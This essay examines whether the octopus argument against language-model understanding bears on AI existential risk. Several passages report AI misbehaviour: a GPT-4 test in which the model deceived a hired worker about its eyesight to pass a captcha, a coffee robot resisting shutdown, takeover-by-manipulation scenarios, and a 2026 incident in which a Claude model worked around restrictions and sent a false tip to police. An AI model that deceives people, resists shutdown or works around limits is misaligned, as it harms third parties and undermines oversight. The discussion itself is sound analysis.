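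One better reply comes from Ramidi and Scharp themselves, who raise the possibility that embedding methods impose a similar structure on whatever data they process, much as a ZIP program turns different kinds of file into the same format. Another is that people make both the texts and the photographs, and tend to write about and photograph the same things, so an octopus filming the sea floor might find much less to match with messages about life on an island. And even if he could match words to pictures, he would learn at most what the words refer to, not what A intends by them.

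Ramidi and Scharp go further and suggest that a language model's words have meaning simply because their patterns derive, through human experience, from patterns in the world. On that account, even the original octopus produces meaningful words without a camera. This definition of meaning differs from Bender and Koller's, and we can't use the experiments to choose between them.

### Bender and Mitchell in 2026

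Bender has been the argument's public voice, and she has not given it up. In her slides, Bender (2025) still described form as the only input to GPT-3 and similar models, and said that the octopus learns only patterns in form.

In May 2026, Bender objected to how people use her phrase "stochastic parrot", writing in *Stochastic Parrots* that it is a description, not a hypothesis, and that the actual argument is in the octopus paper (Bender 2026). She has a point, since Zimmerman and colleagues, writing a few months later, say they are testing a claim that people often take the phrase to imply, and that claim is cruder than anything in the octopus story.

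The 2021 paper describes a language model's text as "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world". That description could still turn out to be false if researchers found that a particular model does represent parts of the world. Salvaggio defends it by distinguishing the world from the picture of it that a model gets from the way people write. But that picture might be accurate enough to count as a model of the world, much as a person can learn a lot about a country from books.

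Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors on the 2021 paper, published her own update in 2026, titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". The title is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2021 paper applied the phrase to language models, not AI in general.

Bender's most important statement in the May post is her allowance that models trained on images as well as text may understand in an "extremely thin" way. This agrees with what she and Koller wrote about photographs in 2020, but it has wider consequences now that many chatbots can process images. For those systems, she no longer uses the octopus argument to rule out understanding altogether. Her disagreement with Bubeck, who told the museum audience that understanding is a continuum, is therefore partly about how much these systems understand, which the octopus argument can't settle.

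## Does the octopus argument count against existential risk?

Three weeks after Weil's profile came out, an open letter drew Bender into the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. By early May it had 27,565 signatures.

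The letter begins with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A note lists twelve works in support, including the parrots paper but not the octopus paper.

This was an odd use of the parrots paper, whose authors don't think language models have any such intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, saying that citing people claims their support only for the sentence that cites them. His defense fails because that sentence is the one about human-competitive intelligence.

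Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected, citing the parrots paper, that talk of powerful minds "misattributes agency" and deceives people into seeing a sentient being behind the text (passage quoted in full in Axbom 2023).

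The octopus argument therefore enters the exchange only indirectly, as the source of the parrots paper's premise that language models have no access to meaning. Not much in the reply depends on that premise. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter they say ‘ignores the actual harms’* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes the reply's main demands, that companies disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. Those demands would be just as reasonable if the models understood language. The letter doesn't depend on the opposite premise either, since nearly all its proposals would still stand if it said "systems" instead of "minds". Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, signed it.

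### Terminators and Magic 8 Balls

Bender's most quoted remark about killer machines comes from Weil's profile. She told Weil that people could respond to the Bing chatbot's talk of hacking as if there were "an agent in there with ill will", which she called "the Terminator fantasy version", or they could notice that the technology encourages them to imagine such an agent. The remark appears shortly after the octopus story, but Bender doesn't mention the octopus. Her remark is closest to the catapult scene, where A gives an empty reply its meaning.

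Bender was probably right about Bing, which could write a threat but had no means of carrying it out. But her two options leave out the possibility that a program could do harm without ill will. It can delete files, for example, if someone gives it access to them and it produces the right command. In the same profile, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but said he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil".

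In May 2023 Altman and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. In a report on the statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) quoted a tweet in which Bender mocked the warning: "Look a monster!" The tweet is about distraction. Goudarzi, not Bender, added that language models don't understand anything.

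Bender made that denial herself in August, in *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype* (2023), an essay written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. They wrote that ChatGPT has "no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives stock answers to any question. The essay mentioned neither the octopus nor the parrot. They offered no argument for the denial and said that people who disagree do so "purely on faith".

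The claim about reasoning also goes further than the octopus paper, which kept reasoning separate from meaning. Bender and Hanna also complained that OpenAI kept its training data secret, and Bender later made the same complaint in her debate with Bubeck.

Bender and Hanna returned to the subject in *The AI Con* (2025), which opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy. Their opening chapter mentions "stochastic parrots" only as one of several joke names for AI, next to "mathy maths". It faintly echoes the octopus paper when it says that a chatbot's language doesn't reflect anyone's "communicative intent", the term that Bender and Koller used to define meaning. But Bender and Hanna use this point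 to explain why people imagine a mind behind the text, and don't argue from it that the software is safe.

### The case that needs no octopus

Bender and Hanna's arguments against existential risk are mostly about attention and money. They describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters in January 2020, after a search of 49 million photographs wrongly matched his driving licence to a video of a theft. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing such harms, and say it suits the companies because it makes them look powerful, "if not godlike". Mitchell made the point about attention more personally, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

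These arguments don't depend on a view about meaning. The software that misidentified Williams wasn't a language model, and his arrest would be just as wrong if ChatGPT understood English perfectly. The argument about attention is strongest as advice on priorities, since senators have limited time, but it doesn't show that existential risk is small. Neither does the wide range of p(doom) estimates. That range is good evidence that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, so it supports an estimate of zero no more than one of 90 percent.

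The argument from motive is weaker. Companies may well benefit when people think their products are powerful enough to end the world, but a warning can be true even if it is self-serving. Self-interest also explains some of the warnings poorly. Many signatories of the pause letter were professors, and the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree to one, which would have hurt the companies considerably.

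net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025), a review of the book, explains that Bender and Hanna regard "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of the same coin, and dismiss the paperclip maximizer as one of the doomers' "fake scenarios". That is a strange complaint from someone who co-wrote the octopus story, because thought experiments are always invented. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna also say that people worried about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, and are building ever larger models instead. This may convict some executives of hypocrisy, but it hardly touches those who asked for the building to stop.

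Bender and Hanna haven't softened their position since. In May 2026, they sharply criticized a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Tegmark, in a podcast episode titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

### From no meaning to no takeover

None of these writings sets out an argument from the octopus to the conclusion that AI can't threaten humanity. But readers who have absorbed both the story and the remarks about Terminators could easily put one together:

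1. A system trained only on form doesn't learn meaning.
2. A system that hasn't learned meaning has no goals or intentions.
3. A system with no goals can't try to take control from people.
4. Such a system therefore poses no existential risk.

The octopus supports only the first claim, about learning. He is a counterexample to the second, since he wants company and sets out to deceive A without knowing any English. A defender can fairly reply that Bender and Koller gave him feelings for the sake of the plot, and that nobody gave any to GPT-3. But then the reason for thinking that GPT-3 has no goals is that it isn't an animal with needs, which has nothing to do with what it could learn from text.

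The step from the third line to the fourth also fails, because people can supply the goals. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs instructions that work, and software that supplies them can contribute to harm even if it has no goals of its own.

The story also includes A's death. By cutting the cable, the octopus removes A's only way of reaching B, who might have known what to do about the bear. Bender and Koller don't draw this lesson, but their example shows that a system can be dangerous because it doesn't understand, if people depend on it.

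### Capability without meaning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, shows that someone can admire the octopus paper and still fear AI. In a 2020 email, he called the paper "a breath of sanity". He had published *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of losing control of AI, in 2019, and he signed the pause letter in 2023.

There is no contradiction here, because Russell's worry does not depend on machines understanding us. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". His best-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. The robot only has to work out which actions lead to the coffee, which it can do without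 fearing death or being able to follow a conversation.

However, "only" in that sentence understates what the robot needs. It has to connect its calculations with real coffee and a real switch, and the octopus can't make that kind of connection with coconuts. Russell can accept this, since he doesn't have to believe that training on text alone would produce such a machine. The machine in his example can be dangerous without communicative intent or consciousness, but it still needs some kind of contact with the world.

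Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They treat wanting as a matter of what a system does. A chess program defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wanted to win, and a human opponent loses whether or not the program feels anything. This is a good answer to the second line of the argument above. It applies less well to the octopus, because the rules of chess completely describe the program's small world, while the octopus has only other people's messages about a world he has never seen. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to show that future systems will steer the real world as well as chess programs steer a game, and that the result will be terrible.

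In his slides *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2023) considers the objection that an AI would have to affect the physical world to be dangerous. He answers that even a system that can only write could do so by manipulating people. One of his examples comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release, when the model got a hired worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers had helped the model, and they concluded that it probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own.

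Häggström also lists Lemoine and Roose, whom Bender would describe as people who saw a mind that wasn't there. The two descriptions are compatible, because if readers readily supply the meaning of empty text, as A does with the catapult, a system may not need to mean anything to influence them. Bender's warning about human credulity therefore supports one of Häggström's premises, but not all of them, because influencing people by accident is much easier than steering them towards a particular result over many steps while some of them grow suspicious.

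Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist, makes a parallel point about consciousness in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). He argues that people confuse consciousness with intelligence, and that only intelligence directly predicts how great a threat a system would be. But he allows that consciousness could affect the risk indirectly, for example if some dangerous ability turned out to require it. Someone who thinks that meaning matters to the risk could likewise argue that some dangerous ability requires a grasp of meaning.

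The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject an earlier step in the argument. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they defend an externalist account of what AI systems say, on which a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as how others have used it. You can talk about Aristotle, for example, without being able to pick him out of a crowd. On this view, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because he got the word from people who used it that way. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they add that we should start from what chatbots visibly do, such as answering questions, and infer that chatbots have knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

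If they are right, the first two lines of the argument are false for today's chatbots. But externalism, like Manning's definition of meaning, doesn't make the octopus any more useful to A. Accepting that the octopus's words have meaning doesn't show that he is dangerous, just as Bender and Koller's denial of it doesn't show that he is harmless.

### If the octopus must fail

The sceptic's best answer is to leave goals aside and rely on the performance claim, which is that systems trained on form fail whenever stock replies are not enough. Taking control from humanity would involve one emergency after another, against opponents who change their plans in response, and no text in the training data would describe the situation. If the performance claim is true, these systems would fail at this, just as the octopus fails to help with a single bear attack. That would be a limit on capability, so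 people who say that capability is all that matters would have to accept it.

This is a much better argument than the one from meaning to goals, but it relies on a claim that has already proved wrong about arithmetic. Even if a system must fail some sufficiently sensitive test, it might fail at harmless tasks and succeed at dangerous ones. The claim also covers only systems trained on form, whereas existential risk concerns what companies may build later, and they are free to include cameras, tools or training on the results of actions. At most, the octopus argument would rule out one way of building a dangerous machine.

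Relying on that limit is risky if it does not exist. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Sam Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, argued that researchers who want to counter hype often understate what language models can do, for instance by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. In his view, this makes researchers less credible when they warn about present harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants, and leaves people less able to prepare for much larger effects later. Bender's use of GPT-2's replies in her 2023 lecture is an example of such understatement. Bowman's warning should worry Bender and Hanna given their own aims, because a reader who finds that ChatGPT is plainly better than a Magic 8 Ball may also stop believing them about facial recognition.

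### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune covered the case the same month, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

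To someone like Russell or Häggström, it would not matter whether Claude knew what a murder is. Claude sent a tip, and a more convincing one might have sent detectives after an innocent person. On this view, the models' tendency to get around obstacles is the important detail, because a more capable system with the same tendency could do far more damage.

The DAIR authors' principle that accountability lies with the builders gives a different reading, in which Anthropic is responsible. The company connected its product to the live internet and took two months to notice what had happened. On this reading, saying that Claude deceived the police misattributes agency, much as blaming the camera for Williams's arrest would.

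Both readings support keeping such systems away from police websites and making companies report incidents quickly. They differ on whether to expect worse behavior from the next model. The octopus argument doesn't help answer that question unless the performance claim holds. The tip doesn't test that claim, because a person who understood every word could have sent the same message.
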